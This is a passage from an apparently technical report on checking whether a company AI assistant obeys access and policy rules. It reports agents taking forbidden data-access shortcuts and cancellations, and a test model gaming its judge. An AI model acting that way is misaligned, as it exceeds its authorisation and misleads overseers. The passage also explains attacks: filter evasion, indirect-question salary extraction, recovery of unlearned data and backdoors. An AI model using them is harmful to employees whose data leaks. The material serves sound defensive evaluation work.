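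For the salary rule, Jayaraman and colleagues' reading makes more sense, since the personnel department is supposed to get salaries from its adapter. But the score averages over groups of documents, so a few salaries could leak even if the score is near 1. A company that puts such a score in a certificate has to explain whether higher or lower is better.

### Models trained to obey a role or a key

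A second approach keeps all the knowledge in one model and trains the model to reveal some of it only to authorised users. In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) use a secret key to unlock restricted knowledge. In *sudoLLM*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues subtly change each query depending on who sent it, and train the model to release sensitive information only when the query carries an authorised user's signal.

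Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues put the user's role in front of each request (*Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, 2025). They fine-tuned six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for an invented organisation with 20 roles, then tested them on new and reworded requests. On requests adapted from an existing collection, the models answered 24 to 34 percent of those they should have refused, and refused 17 to 23 percent of those they should have answered. Software had assigned these requests to roles by grouping similar texts, so some boundaries between roles were probably harder to learn than a rule like "never reveal a salary". Still, even 24 percent is a very high failure rate for an access rule.

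These error rates were measured in tests. The system's design doesn't guarantee them, because the restricted facts remain in weights used for every user's request. Keys in the prompt have another weakness. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* that, in earlier experiments, training on a small number of examples was enough to restore a locked ability without the key. The company's employees can't fine-tune the assistant through a chat window, but anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can.

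A company that trains a model to obey roles also has to anticipate what each role will be allowed to see. If an employee moves to the personnel department, the login system reports a new role and the model needs no change. But if the model learned that all managers may see salaries and the company later changes that rule, it has to train the model again.

#### Keys that change which weights the model uses

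A key can do more if it selects different weights. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) train one adapter that reveals personal data and another that masks it. A small router activates the revealing adapter only if the request starts with a valid key, and in their tests it always selected the right adapter. If someone steals a key, the company can replace it and refit the router without retraining the model or the adapters. Without a key, protection still depends on how much personal data the masking missed before training.

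El Feghali and colleagues build the separation into the model from the start. Their key lists which weights in the network must change places, about 5 percent of the total. The network runs as an ordinary public model unless someone applies the key, which rearranges those weights and gives the model additional knowledge. The researchers trained both arrangements together on public text, then trained the keyed one on private data while penalising any change in the public one.

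In one test that closely resembles the company's problem, they trained a small model on 400 invented biographies, each with an age, profession, hobby and salary. The keyed version recalled all of them, and the public version recalled none. An attacker who fine-tuned the public version on half of the biographies recovered nothing about the other half, even after 100 passes through the data. Someone who knew 90 percent of the key recovered almost nothing.

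The results are impressive, but the models had only 180 and 650 million parameters, and El Feghali and colleagues don't prove that no attack works. Private training also left statistical traces that partly reveal which weights the key moves. A company can't apply the method to a model it has already trained in the ordinary way, because rearranging that model's weights destroys what it has learned.

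### Changing the model's activations during use

Some methods can be applied after the rule changes, and they modify the model's *activations* instead of its weights. Activations are the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next while it processes a request. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* that the same question, asked under different stated permissions, produces distinguishable activations in the middle layers.

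Their method uses a small set of labelled questions to compute an *anchor* for each permission, which is the average activation for that permission. When a user with permission p asks a question, the system measures how far the activation h is from that user's anchor c_p. If it is close, the model continues normally, and if it is very far away, the system refuses. In between, the system replaces h with

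h + α(c_p − h) − β Σ(c_j − h),

where the sum covers the anchors c_j of the permissions that the user lacks. The first correction moves the activation towards the user's own anchor, and the second moves it away from the others. In one dimension, with h = 4, the user's anchor at 1 and one forbidden anchor at 6, the researchers' settings of α = 0.6 and β = 0.02 give 4 − 1.8 − 0.04 = 2.16. Real activations have thousands of dimensions.

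Sun and colleagues' method, PERMIT, learns the few directions in the activations that vary with permission and changes only those. It needs training examples for each permission, but it adds weights equal to about 0.002 percent of the model. The table shows how often each method failed with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and gives the better of two versions of PERMIT.

| Test | No permission rules | Rules in the prompt | Activations changed |
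|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, ordinary questions | 2.5% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, attacks | 90.3% | 27.8% | 9.3% |
| Sun and colleagues, ordinary questions | 96.8% | 9.0% | 0.0% |
| Sun and colleagues, attacks | Not reported | 14.0% | 1.0% |

The two papers' percentages are not comparable. Zhang and colleagues measured violations on ordinary questions by how often restricted terms appeared in the answers, so "she earns more than anyone else on the team" might not count as a violation. Sun and colleagues counted the answers that disclosed restricted information. With another model, Qwen2.5-7B, PERMIT still leaked in 2.5 percent of cases.

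Neither experiment tested the company's situation. Zhang and colleagues used unmodified models and newly invented company data, so the models had never learned the restricted facts. Sun and colleagues supplied the medical records in the prompt, where a permission check before retrieval could have withheld the restricted fields. A method that stops a model from repeating text in its prompt may not stop it from recalling a salary learned in training. The company could test this on its own fine-tuned model, but it would still only get an error rate. Sun and colleagues say that PERMIT offers no formal guarantee and should strengthen existing access controls instead of replacing them.

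### Filtering what the assistant says

The company can add a filter without preparing anything in advance. The filter could compare each answer with the payroll list and block any that contains an employee's name and current salary. This would catch plain disclosures, but a user could get around it by asking for the salary in Roman numerals, or for a poem in which the number of letters in each word gives the next digit.

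Indirect questions are a bigger problem because their answers can reveal a salary without containing it, so a filter that checks only the answers can't detect the leak. Suppose an employee earns a whole number of thousands between 40,000 and 103,000 dollars, which leaves 64 possibilities. A colleague asks whether an offer of 72,000 dollars would be a raise for that employee. A truthful yes or no halves the possibilities, so six such questions, each chosen to halve the remaining possibilities, reveal the exact salary.

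The filter therefore has to read the question too, and it should block every answer about an individual's pay unless the user works in the personnel department. This stricter rule is easier to check because it depends on the topic, not on whether the answer is true. Recognising the topic still takes judgment, so the company needs a guard model with a measured error rate.

There is little direct evidence on how well filters protect facts in a model's weights. The closest evidence comes from Almheiri and colleagues, who also trained separate classifiers to decide whether a role may make a request. On the same adapted collection, the twelve classifiers wrongly approved 18 to 58 percent of forbidden requests. They received only the request. An output filter also receives the answer, so a good one might do considerably better.

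### Unlearning the salaries

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in its training set. It only partly avoids retraining, because it alters the weights through further training, but it requires much less training than starting again. The result is a new model, so the company has to repeat the tests it ran on the old one.

A typical method trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely, with a penalty for changing its other behaviour. The model may then stop giving a salary when asked, but the information can still be in the weights.

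Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, demonstrated this with 400 invented people. They trained a model on each person's year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, then applied five unlearning methods to part of the data. Their auditor had full access to the unlearned model and looked for the answers among the tokens that unlearning had made unlikely. A model normally produces the most likely next token, but the auditor considered only letters and digits and chose the *least* likely one at each step.

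For a salary of 64,000 dollars, the original model would assign 6 the highest probability as the first digit. Unlearning lowers that probability, but if 6 becomes the least likely digit, it is just as easy to identify. With one unlearning method, the model usually answered direct questions about postcodes with nonsense, but the auditor recovered up to 97 percent of the postcodes. Hu and colleagues consider their attack simple, so a better one might recover more.

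#### When compression brings facts back

Forgotten facts sometimes return without an attack. Companies often compress a model by rounding its weights, which can undo the small changes that unlearning makes. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.49 and the compressed model stores only one decimal place, both values become 0.5.

Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested seven unlearning methods and found that models that passed a forgetting test at full precision regained some of the unlearned content when compressed to 4 bits per weight, but not when compressed to 8 bits. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that more than 80 percent of the forgotten knowledge came back in some settings.

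Newer unlearning methods withstand compression better. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its method's unlearning largely survives compression to 8 and 4 bits. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also found that most of the forgetting persisted at 4 bits, although some memorised news text returned. But surviving compression doesn't prove that the facts are gone. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, compression recovered little private information, while choosing the least likely characters recovered a great deal. Ordinary users may also be able to recover supposedly erased information, since *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) notes that carefully constructed prompts can bring it back.

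#### Checking against a model that never knew

Any model can learn the salaries if an auditor trains it on them, so recovering them this way doesn't show that an unlearned model had retained them. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which concerns models that process images as well as text, therefore compares the unlearned model with a control trained only on the data that was not meant to be forgotten. Both receive the same amount of further training. If the unlearned model learns the forgotten facts consistently faster than the control, it probably retained some trace of them.

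The company could train both the unlearned model and the control on the salaries of half its employees, then test them on the other half. The control can only predict those salaries from job titles and similar clues. If the unlearned model does clearly better, it still retains some salary information. If both do equally well, this test hasn't detected any retained information, but another might.

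To get the control, the company would have to fine-tune the developer's original model again on the internal documents without the salaries. That is the retraining it hoped to avoid, and once it had the control, the company might as well deploy it. Unlearning makes more sense when the unwanted data were in the original training set, because only the developer could rebuild the model without them, and only at enormous cost.

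### What can be certified if nothing was separated

The company trained one model on all its internal documents, so it can't certify that the model is unable to reveal salaries. Filters, activation changes and unlearning can make disclosure rarer, but none of them proves that the information is inaccessible.

The company can still get a guarantee by construction if it controls who uses the model. It started from a general-purpose model, so it can reserve the fine-tuned version for the personnel department and give everyone else the original. The original weights don't depend on the company's payroll, so the argument for separate adapters applies here too. If the company fine-tuned with a single adapter, it only has to switch the adapter off for other users. The salary rule then becomes an access rule about which users may use which model, and a gate can enforce it.

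The certificate for this arrangement would have to identify the exact original weights and state that their developer never received the payroll documents. It should also limit the claim to salaries from internal records, because the original model may have learned an executive's pay from a published annual report. The two models must not share conversation memory, and nothing the fine-tuned model writes may enter the document store for other users without a permission check. Otherwise, a meeting summary written for the personnel department could reveal a salary to the whole company.

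Other employees lose what the assistant learned from the internal documents. Retrieval can replace much of this, and the company can change its permissions at any time. But retrieval works only if the search finds the right passages, and a prompt holds far less than the 50 million tokens that Fleshman and colleagues used to train each adapter, on average. Fine-tuning the original model again after removing every document that reveals salaries would restore more of the lost knowledge, but the company would have to find all of those documents.

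If everyone has to keep using the fine-tuned model, the company can certify only a test result. It could report how often, with a particular filter in place, people outside the personnel department obtained a salary using stated methods and a stated number of attempts. This result would apply only to users who reach the model through that filter. Someone with a copy of the weights could remove the filter and, as Hu and colleagues' auditor did, read the probabilities directly.

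## Testing the system against the new rules

A gate with correct rules can still fail in use. The ledger may take a minute to show a payment, an engineer may have connected a tool that bypasses the gate, or the guard model may misclassify a new kind of email. To find such faults, the company has to run the whole system on cases derived from the new rules and check what it does.

The company needs two sets of tests. Designed cases, many of them close to a limit in the new rules, are useful for finding faults, but they can't show how often violations will occur, because real tasks are rarely so close to a limit. To estimate that rate, the company also needs a random sample of realistic tasks.

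### Deriving cases from a rule and its amendment

Suppose management lowers the transfer cap from 5,000 to 3,000 dollars a day. An engineer could derive these cases:

| Kind of case | Already paid today | Request | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | 0 | Pay 2,000 dollars | Allow | Allow |
| Forbidden | 2,800 | Pay 2,500 dollars | Block | Block |
| On the boundary | 2,800 | Pay 200 dollars | Allow | Allow |
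| Just over the boundary | 2,800 | Pay 201 dollars | Allow | Block |
| Changed verdict | 2,800 | Pay 1,500 dollars | Allow | Block |
| Combination | 0 | Pay 1,000 dollars, then email an employee's medical note to an unapproved recipient | Allow the payment, block the email | Allow the payment, block the email |

The company's definitions of "a day" and "one recipient" also create boundaries, so the engineer should add payments just before and after midnight and payments to two accounts of the same supplier.

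A system that still applies the old cap would pass four of the six cases and fail only the two where the verdict changed. The solver that compares the two policy versions can list requests that one version allows and the other forbids, so the engineer doesn't have to think of all such cases. For the personal-data rule, people have to write them, as they do for the flip pairs that test guard models. It helps to also run each changed case on the old system. If the old system also blocks the payment of 1,500 dollars, something other than the new cap is blocking it, and the case doesn't test the amendment.

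### Running the whole system and scoring its actions

The tests should use the complete system with its gate on, connected to copies of the bank and mail systems. Testing the model alone would miss faults in the connections, and it wouldn't show how blocking an action can change what the model proposes next. For each test, the engineer should record what the model proposed, what the gate decided and what took effect. If the model never proposes the forbidden payment, the test doesn't show whether the gate would block it, and the engineer should send the payment request to the gate directly.

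*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows how a gate can fail when it receives incomplete information. The study ran 2,160 customer-service conversations in which agents could change airline bookings and shop orders. Without gates, agents made a forbidden change in 11.1 percent of conversations. Adding gates that checked the evidence, requested corrections or handed the case to a person did not significantly reduce that rate. In the cases Im traced, the gates rejected valid requests because the summary they received left out the order's status and the customer's login.

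The same study shows why the final answer is a poor guide to compliance. In one conversation, a customer asked for a cancellation that the policy forbade. The agent cancelled the booking, the conversation ended politely, and the language model used as a judge passed the transcript. Human reviewers confirmed 11 such forbidden changes. The judge passed at least 10 of them, with or without the policy document. A judge based on a stronger model passed six without the document. With it, that judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations in which the agent had acted correctly.

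A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether the task permitted a change with whether the agent made one. This works only in tests where someone has decided the right outcome beforehand. The program would also pass a permitted payment of the wrong amount, so the company should compare each entry in the bank's ledger and the outgoing mail log with the actions it expects.

Checking only the final state isn't enough either. If the assistant pays 500 dollars over the cap and then gets a refund, the final balance is correct even though the assistant broke the rule.

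### Checking the tests with a solver

The expected results can be wrong too, especially if a language model writes them. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) generates tests from a written manual and uses a solver to look for mistakes in them. For each scenario, a language model writes a set of checks C on the trace, such as "the assistant looks up today's total before it pays". Separately, it writes a world model W from the same part of the manual. W describes when the policy permits each tool and what changes after the assistant uses it.

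Suppose a supplier has received 2,800 dollars today and the user asks for a payment of 500. The model writes only the check about looking up the total, while W permits a payment only if the new total is at most 3,000. In simplified form, the solver searches for a trace t such that

C(t) ∧ ¬W(t).

The solver finds a trace in which the assistant looks up the total and then pays 500 dollars. This trace passes the checks in C but breaks the rule in W, so C needs another condition that forbids the payment. A language model decides whether C or W is wrong and proposes a correction, and the solver searches again.

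The second search looks for checks that are too strict. For each check c, the solver looks for a trace that satisfies W and all the other checks but fails c. If the model has required an email to the user after every refusal, but the policy does not require one, the solver will find a permitted trace without the email. A language model then decides whether to delete the check.

Anand and colleagues used GPT 5.4 to generate 703 tests in six domains, from manuals of up to 16,644 words. After at most five rounds of correction and a final review by the researchers, 285 tests remained. People would have to resolve the rest. The solver considered traces of at most 16 steps, so it could miss a conflict that appears only in a longer one. A misreading that occurs in both C and W would also go unnoticed. The researchers found none among the tests that passed, but the same model wrote both C and W.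 If the company has already approved formal rules, it can compare the checks with those rules instead of with a model's second draft.

Six models attempted the 285 tasks. In 76 percent of the 10,895 failed checks, the agent had left out a required tool call or a step on which the order of other steps depended. A test suite that checked only for forbidden actions would have missed these omissions.

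### How well models follow a policy in the prompt

The most widely used tests of this kind come from *τ²-bench*, in which an agent receives a company's policy in its prompt, talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to change records. Scores differ greatly by domain. On Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, the best models complete 99.1 percent of tasks. On OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, the top score for airline tasks was 80.0 percent in November 2026. On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, where the agent must find the relevant policy in a large collection of documents, the best model scored 51.3 percent.

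These scores measure task completion rather than compliance. An agent can fail a task because it gives the customer a wrong total, and it can pass a task that calls for a refusal by doing nothing. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tests GPT 5.4 with the policy only in its prompt, and reports tasks where the agent must prevent a forbidden change separately from the others. Scores on those tasks come closest to measuring compliance.

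| Domain | Must refuse, one run | Must refuse, all four runs | Must act, one run | Must act, all four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 86.5% | 75.0% | 43.3% | 19.2% |
| Retail | 92.9% | 85.7% | 79.2% | 57.9% |
| Telecom | 72.1% | 44.2% | 18.0% | 4.2% |

The retail figures for refusals come from only seven tasks. When a second model tracked the agent's required steps and prompted it with the next one, the single-run success rate on refusal tasks rose to 97.9 percent for airline and 89.5 percent for telecom. These are large improvements, but the rates are still too low to certify compliance.

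GPT 5.4 completed 38 percent of all telecom tasks in this experiment, although other models score 99 percent on the same benchmark. Part of the difference may come from the surrounding software, since the later GPT 5.5 scored 87.7 percent in *XYEval* (2026). A company therefore can't assume that its own system will match a model's published score.

*XYEval* also tested what happens when the customer makes misleading suggestions.

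| Model | Airline, normal | Airline, misleading | Retail, normal | Retail, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 90.0% | 52.0% | 89.5% | 78.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.0% | 64.0% | 88.6% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.0% | 42.0% | 87.7% | 66.7% |

The policies in these benchmarks are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, come closer to testing a changed rule. They looked for τ-bench tasks where the written policy and the expected action disagreed, and treated the expected action as what the company really wanted. For example, the text allowed refunds to insured customers who cancelled for "health or weather reasons", but the expected action was to give refunds for other unforeseen reasons too. They wrote a simpler version of each of these tasks, a more complicated one and one with a different customer.

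The table shows how often Gemini 3 Pro handled the 21 related airline tasks correctly.

| What the model had | One run | All four runs |
|---|---|---|
| The old policy text | 1% | 0% |
| Notes from a developer's feedback on earlier tasks | 74% | 48% |
| Notes from the exact clarification | 90% | 87% |

The model was following the text it had, so the 1 percent isn't disobedience. With the right text, it still failed in about one run in ten. One revision of the notes was also too broad. After learning that the insurance covered more reasons, the agent approved a voluntary cancellation that should not have qualified, and a later task exposed the mistake. Tests of an amendment therefore need both cases the change covers and cases just outside it.

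These experiments suggest that a model given a new policy only in its prompt handles roughly 70 to 93 percent of the relevant cases correctly. Newer models than those tested may do better, but a company that wants at most one violation in 1,000 cases would need a very large improvement.

### Looking for violations on purpose

An agent may exceed its permissions because more access looks useful, even when no one is trying to mislead it. In an example from *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), an agent drafting a follow-up email already had the contact details it needed, but it also searched private customer records and a manager's mailbox. The finished email might look fine, so only a record of what the agent read would reveal the problem.

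Cao and colleagues built 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting but forbidden shortcut, and tested 13 models on them in 25,207 runs. The six models that completed at least 90 percent of tasks took a shortcut in 43 to 61 percent of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, completed 92 percent of tasks but did so without a violation in only 40 percent of runs. At least one run succeeded without a violation for 86 percent of the tasks the researchers analysed, so the shortcuts were mostly avoidable.

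These rates don't predict how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because the researchers kept a task only if an agent took a shortcut in at least two of eight trial runs. They call the result a stress test. One of the two models in the trials, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, later had the highest violation rate, perhaps partly because of this selection. Some of the boundaries were also professional norms that the instructions didn't state. The company's own tests should offer similar temptations, but with rules that the assistant has been given.

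The experiment also shows why compliance and task completion should be reported together. Making Qwen3.6-35B-A3B plan its steps before acting cut its violation rate from 61 to 8 percent. But in runs without a violation, its task completion rate fell from 94 to 23 percent.

#### Training a model to act as the tester

Fixed test scripts miss many violations because they can't react to what the agent does. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to play a customer and look for violations by a flight-booking agent with eight tools and 20 rules. The tester saw only the conversation, but its training reward was based on the full trace. The first violation of a rule earned full credit, the second earned half credit, and later ones earned none, which encouraged the tester to look for new kinds of violations.

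The table shows how many of the 20 rules each tester caused the agent to break at least once in 50 conversations.

| Tester | Rules broken |
|---|---|
| Fixed scripts | 1 |
| Untrained model with 30 billion parameters | 7 |
| The same larger model with a few examples | 9 |
| Trained model with 4 billion parameters | 11 |
| Larger model playing a cooperative customer | 12 |

The cooperative customer did slightly better than the trained tester because it completed bookings and so reached a rule that applies only at that stage. The fixed scripts did as well as the trained tester once an expert had specified what triggers each rule. A company that knows its own rules well may therefore be able to do much of its testing with carefully designed cases.

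Mishra and colleagues first reported that the trained tester had found 12 violated rules. But a language model judged four of the rules, and it agreed with human labels in only 39.6 percent of the cases checked. One version of the tester had learned to exploit the judge's errors. During training, the judge's reports of missing confirmations rose from 133 to 302, and a fixed check confirmed none of them. Replacing the judge with fixed checks reduced the number of violated rules found to 11.

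Even the trained tester left important rules untested, because over 90 percent of the agent's tool calls were searches. In one conversation the tester repeatedly asked for eight seats, but the agent never tried to book, so the passenger limit wasn't tested. A report on such tests should include how often each rule could have been broken, because zero violations of the passenger limit would be little evidence of compliance if no test reached a booking.

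### When the policy is ambiguous

Some apparent violations are disagreements about what the policy means. The company's withdrawal rule forbids the assistant to "send" anything after the user withdraws access. If the assistant then pays an invoice that the user approved earlier, a test that counts payments as sending would mark this as a failure, even though a careful employee might read the rule as covering only messages.

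In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) calls a point in a policy a *policy loophole* when the text supports more than one action but the test accepts only one. There are five types.

- The policy doesn't cover the situation.
- A rule covers the topic but omits an edge case.
- Two clear rules conflict.
- A rule depends on a term that the policy never defines.
- Several actions are each permitted, but the policy leaves open whether an agent may combine them.

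Cao found 17 loopholes in the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, and they affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. Three models succeeded in 37 percent of runs on those seven tasks and 51 percent on the others. GPT-5, the strongest model, had the largest gap, succeeding in 32.1 percent of runs on the affected tasks and 64.5 percent on the others. Cao argues from this that the affected tasks can't simply be harder. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because GPT-5 had only 28 runs on the seven tasks.

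One airline clause lets an agent compensate a customer for a delay after "changing or cancelling" the booking. Agents read the change or cancellation as a condition and withheld the compensation, but the expected answer was to pay it. On one task, all 12 runs failed for this reason. Choi and colleagues used a task based on the same clause, treated the expected answer as the airline's real intention, and rewrote the clause to match. Only the owner of a policy can say which reading is right, and a benchmark's policy has no owner.

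Cao's method for separating loopholes from model errors has two stages. Before running any tests, a reviewer reads each clause and asks whether it covers the situation, settles the edge cases, combines clearly with other clauses and relies on unstated assumptions. After the tests, the reviewer examines each failure. It counts as a loophole only if the agent relied on a particular clause, that clause is unclear, and a competent person could have defended the same decision. The company can then treat the causes differently:

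| Cause of the failure | What the policy supports | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| System error | Only the expected action | Fix the system |
| Loophole | Both actions | Have the policy's owner choose a reading and rewrite the clause |
| Wrong expected result | Not the expected action | Correct the test |

The first stage matters because engineers who already know the results may be tempted to excuse every failure as an ambiguity. Cao identified all 17 loopholes from the text before looking at any runs. Cao also recommends reporting scores with and without the affected tasks, so readers can see how much the classification affects the scores.

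Correcting individual tests is not enough if the policy itself is unclear. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of the original 50 airline tasks have known faults in their grading or specification. Sierra, which made the benchmark, included corrections in its later τ³-bench. But according to Cao, the corrections to the seven affected tasks changed the customers' instructions or the expected actions, but not the policy. Two tasks that depend on the same unclear clause now require opposite answers.

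A gate can also remove an ambiguity by enforcing one reading. The retail policy didn't specify whether a customer could cancel an order after changing it, but the tools rejected any further change, so the models' interpretations had no effect. The company's gate does the same when it computes "today's total" from midnight, though someone still has to confirm that management intended this reading.

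### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose every test in a random sample has the same unknown chance p of a violation, and the tests are independent. The chance that n tests are all clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996. To show that the violation rate is at most 0.1 percent, the company needs 2,995 clean tests. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5 percent of series of 2,995 tests would be entirely clean.

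As in the AWS calculation about agents' errors, a rate of 0.1 percent per action leaves only a 36.8 percent chance of getting through 1,000 independent actions without a violation. To keep the chance of any violation in 1,000 actions below 1 percent, the rate per action must satisfy

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≥ 0.99,

which means that p can be at most about 0.001 percent. Showing this takes about 298,000 clean tests of single actions.

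| Claim | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| At most 1% violations per action | 299 |
| At most 0.1% violations per action | 2,995 |
| At most a 1% chance of any violation in 1,000 actions | About 298,000 |

The company could instead test complete runs of 1,000 actions each, and 299 clean runs would support the last claim. This takes about the same total number of actions, but doesn't assume that actions within a run are independent. Few companies would run either set of tests for every amendment. They don't have to for the transfer cap, because a proof about the gate covers all amounts, and tests only need to check the proof's assumptions.

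If the tests find one violation, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the company would need about 4,740 tests, with no more than one violation, to support a violation rate of at most 0.1 percent. It also can't keep repeating the test series until one comes out clean, with no violations. If the true rate is 0.1 percent, each series of 2,995 tests has a 5 percent chance of being clean, and 14 series have a more than 50 percent chance of including at least one clean one. The company should choose the number of tests and permitted violations in advance. If it fixes a fault, it has a new system and must start counting again with new tests.

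### When the calculation doesn't apply

#### Dependent tests

Suppose the company writes 30 scenarios, runs each 100 times and finds no violation. If the result depends entirely on the scenario, these 3,000 runs contain only 30 independent tests, and the upper bound is 9.5 percent instead of 0.1 percent. If repeated runs are only partly alike, the effective number of tests is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

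where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for independent runs to 1 for identical ones. With n = 3,000, m = 100 and ρ = 0.5, that is about 59 tests.

Agents often get the same result when they repeat a task. In Kang and colleagues' airline tasks that required a refusal, GPT 5.4 succeeded in 86.5 percent of single runs. If every run had independently had that chance of success, the model would have succeeded four times in a row on 56 percent of tasks. It did so on 75 percent, because its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. In the authorization tests, the models most prone to shortcuts committed violations in about 83 to 86 percent of their runs on tasks where they committed at least one.

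If no run violates the policy, the results give no way to estimate ρ, so the cautious choice is to count scenarios instead of runs. Some repetition of each scenario is still useful because a single run can miss a violation. OpenRouter describes a model that refused a forbidden cancellation in one run and carried it out in another.

#### Tests against an adversary

The calculation assumes a fixed chance of a violation, but an attacker looks for inputs that raise it. At a rate of 0.1 percent per try, even an attacker who learned nothing from failed attempts would have a 63.2 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent tries. An attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it. The results for misleading customers in *XYEval* show how much certain kinds of users can raise the violation rate, even without a deliberate attack.

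Random tests that find no violations can't prove that every attack would fail, however many tests the company runs. The company can report that a particular tester found no violation with a stated number of attempts and level of access. To make a stronger claim, it needs a proof or a gate that holds for any input an attacker could write.

#### Tests unlike real use

A rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Without gates, Im found forbidden changes in 19.3 percent of airline conversations but only 0.8 percent of retail ones. The overall rate of 11.1 percent therefore applies only to the mix Im tested. At the same airline and retail rates, a company with 90 percent airline conversations and 10 percent retail would have an overall rate of about 17.5 percent. The simulated customer can also affect the rate. OpenRouter notes that its simulator sometimes ends a conversation too early or reveals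 its hidden instructions.

The company should draw its random sample from recent requests and report results for each important kind of task. It can then recalculate the overall rate when the mix of tasks changes. Neither step helps if a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Old requests may also be a poor guide to behaviour under a new rule. Once the cap falls to 3,000 dollars, employees with a 4,000-dollar invoice may start asking the assistant to split the payment over two days or two accounts, which they had no reason to do before. The engineer has to invent such requests at first, then replace them with real ones as they arrive.

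## What an auditor can conclude from limited access

Suppose a customer doesn't want to rely on the company's own tests and hires an outside auditor to check the five rules. The auditor's conclusions depend on what the company lets them see. They might only be able to send messages to the assistant, or they might also get its logs, its weights, or an employee's level of access in the company's office.

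*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls query-only access *black-box*. *White-box* access includes the weights, the activations and the ability to fine-tune. *Outside-the-box* access means information about how a developer built and runs the system, such as training data, documentation and internal test results. Logs and staff-level access mostly provide outside-the-box information.

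| Access | A claim the auditor can support | A claim the auditor can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | The assistant revealed no salary in answer to 3,000 listed questions | No question would make it reveal one |
| Logs | No payment recorded in October broke the transfer cap | The log contains every payment |
| Weights | The small network for confidential files never grants access below a stated clearance | Nobody has planted hidden behaviour in the assistant |
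| Staff-level access | Every bank connection the engineers know of passes through the gate | No other connection exists |

Violations are easier to establish than compliance. If the assistant reveals one salary, queries alone prove that it broke the rule.

Logs record real use, but a payment that bypassed the gate may also have bypassed the log, so the auditor should compare the log with the bank statement. Logs also can't establish whether the assistant complies with the calendar rule, because they don't show what it would have offered if the reason for a busy slot had been different.

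### Why clean queries can't clear a model

Suppose a model accepts D possible inputs, always gives the same answer to the same input, and breaks a rule on exactly one input. An auditor tries D − 1 inputs, and every answer follows the rule. A model that never breaks the rule could have given the same answers, so the auditor can't tell which model they have. They can clear the model with certainty only by trying all D inputs. If they try q different inputs at random, their chance of finding the bad one is q/D.

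A language model with a vocabulary of V tokens has Vⁿ possible prompts of length n. With V = 50,000, there are 125 trillion prompts of three tokens, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years. There are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that practical verification needs a structured set of inputs instead of every string up to some length. The company can sometimes create one. If employees request files through a form that lists 200 people and 300 files, there are only 60,000 possible requests, and an auditor could try them all in a minute at 1,000 requests per second. This works only if the model's answer depends on nothing except the form.

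A single bad input is the hardest case. Random queries can still limit how common violations are, as in the earlier sample-size calculations.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it ever outputs a salary. The same is true of any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack.

This is because any program Q can be turned into a new program that runs Q silently and then prints a salary. The new program prints the salary if and only if Q halts, so being able to tell whether any given program prints a salary would mean solving the halting problem, the same obstacle that makes some rules about history undecidable.

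The theorem doesn't forbid a proof about a particular program. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains that such proofs usually rely on an *invariant*, a property that is true at the start, stays true after every step, and rules out a violation. For the company's gate, the invariant could be that today's total for each recipient is at most 5,000 dollars. It is true at midnight, when every total is zero, and the gate allows only payments that keep it true. This short argument covers every possible sequence of payments, as long as the gate handles them one at a time.

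A fixed network on a bounded set of inputs is also much simpler than an arbitrary program. It computes each output in a fixed number of steps, and a computer that stores numbers with limited precision can represent only finitely many inputs. Trying them all would settle any question about the network's outputs, but this can require too much computation to be feasible. A memory of only 40 bytes has about 10⁹⁶ possible states. The proofs about small networks described earlier succeed because they cover whole regions of inputs at once.

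Rice's theorem matters more if the assistant can write and run its own programs. No checker can correctly judge all of those programs in advance, so the company has to limit what they can do when they run.

### Behaviour planted so that tests miss it

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies what a dishonest trainer could hide in a model. In one example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for loan decisions. The firm could plant a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that makes the model approve any application after a tiny change, such as different final digits in the requested amount, and then sell this trick to applicants.

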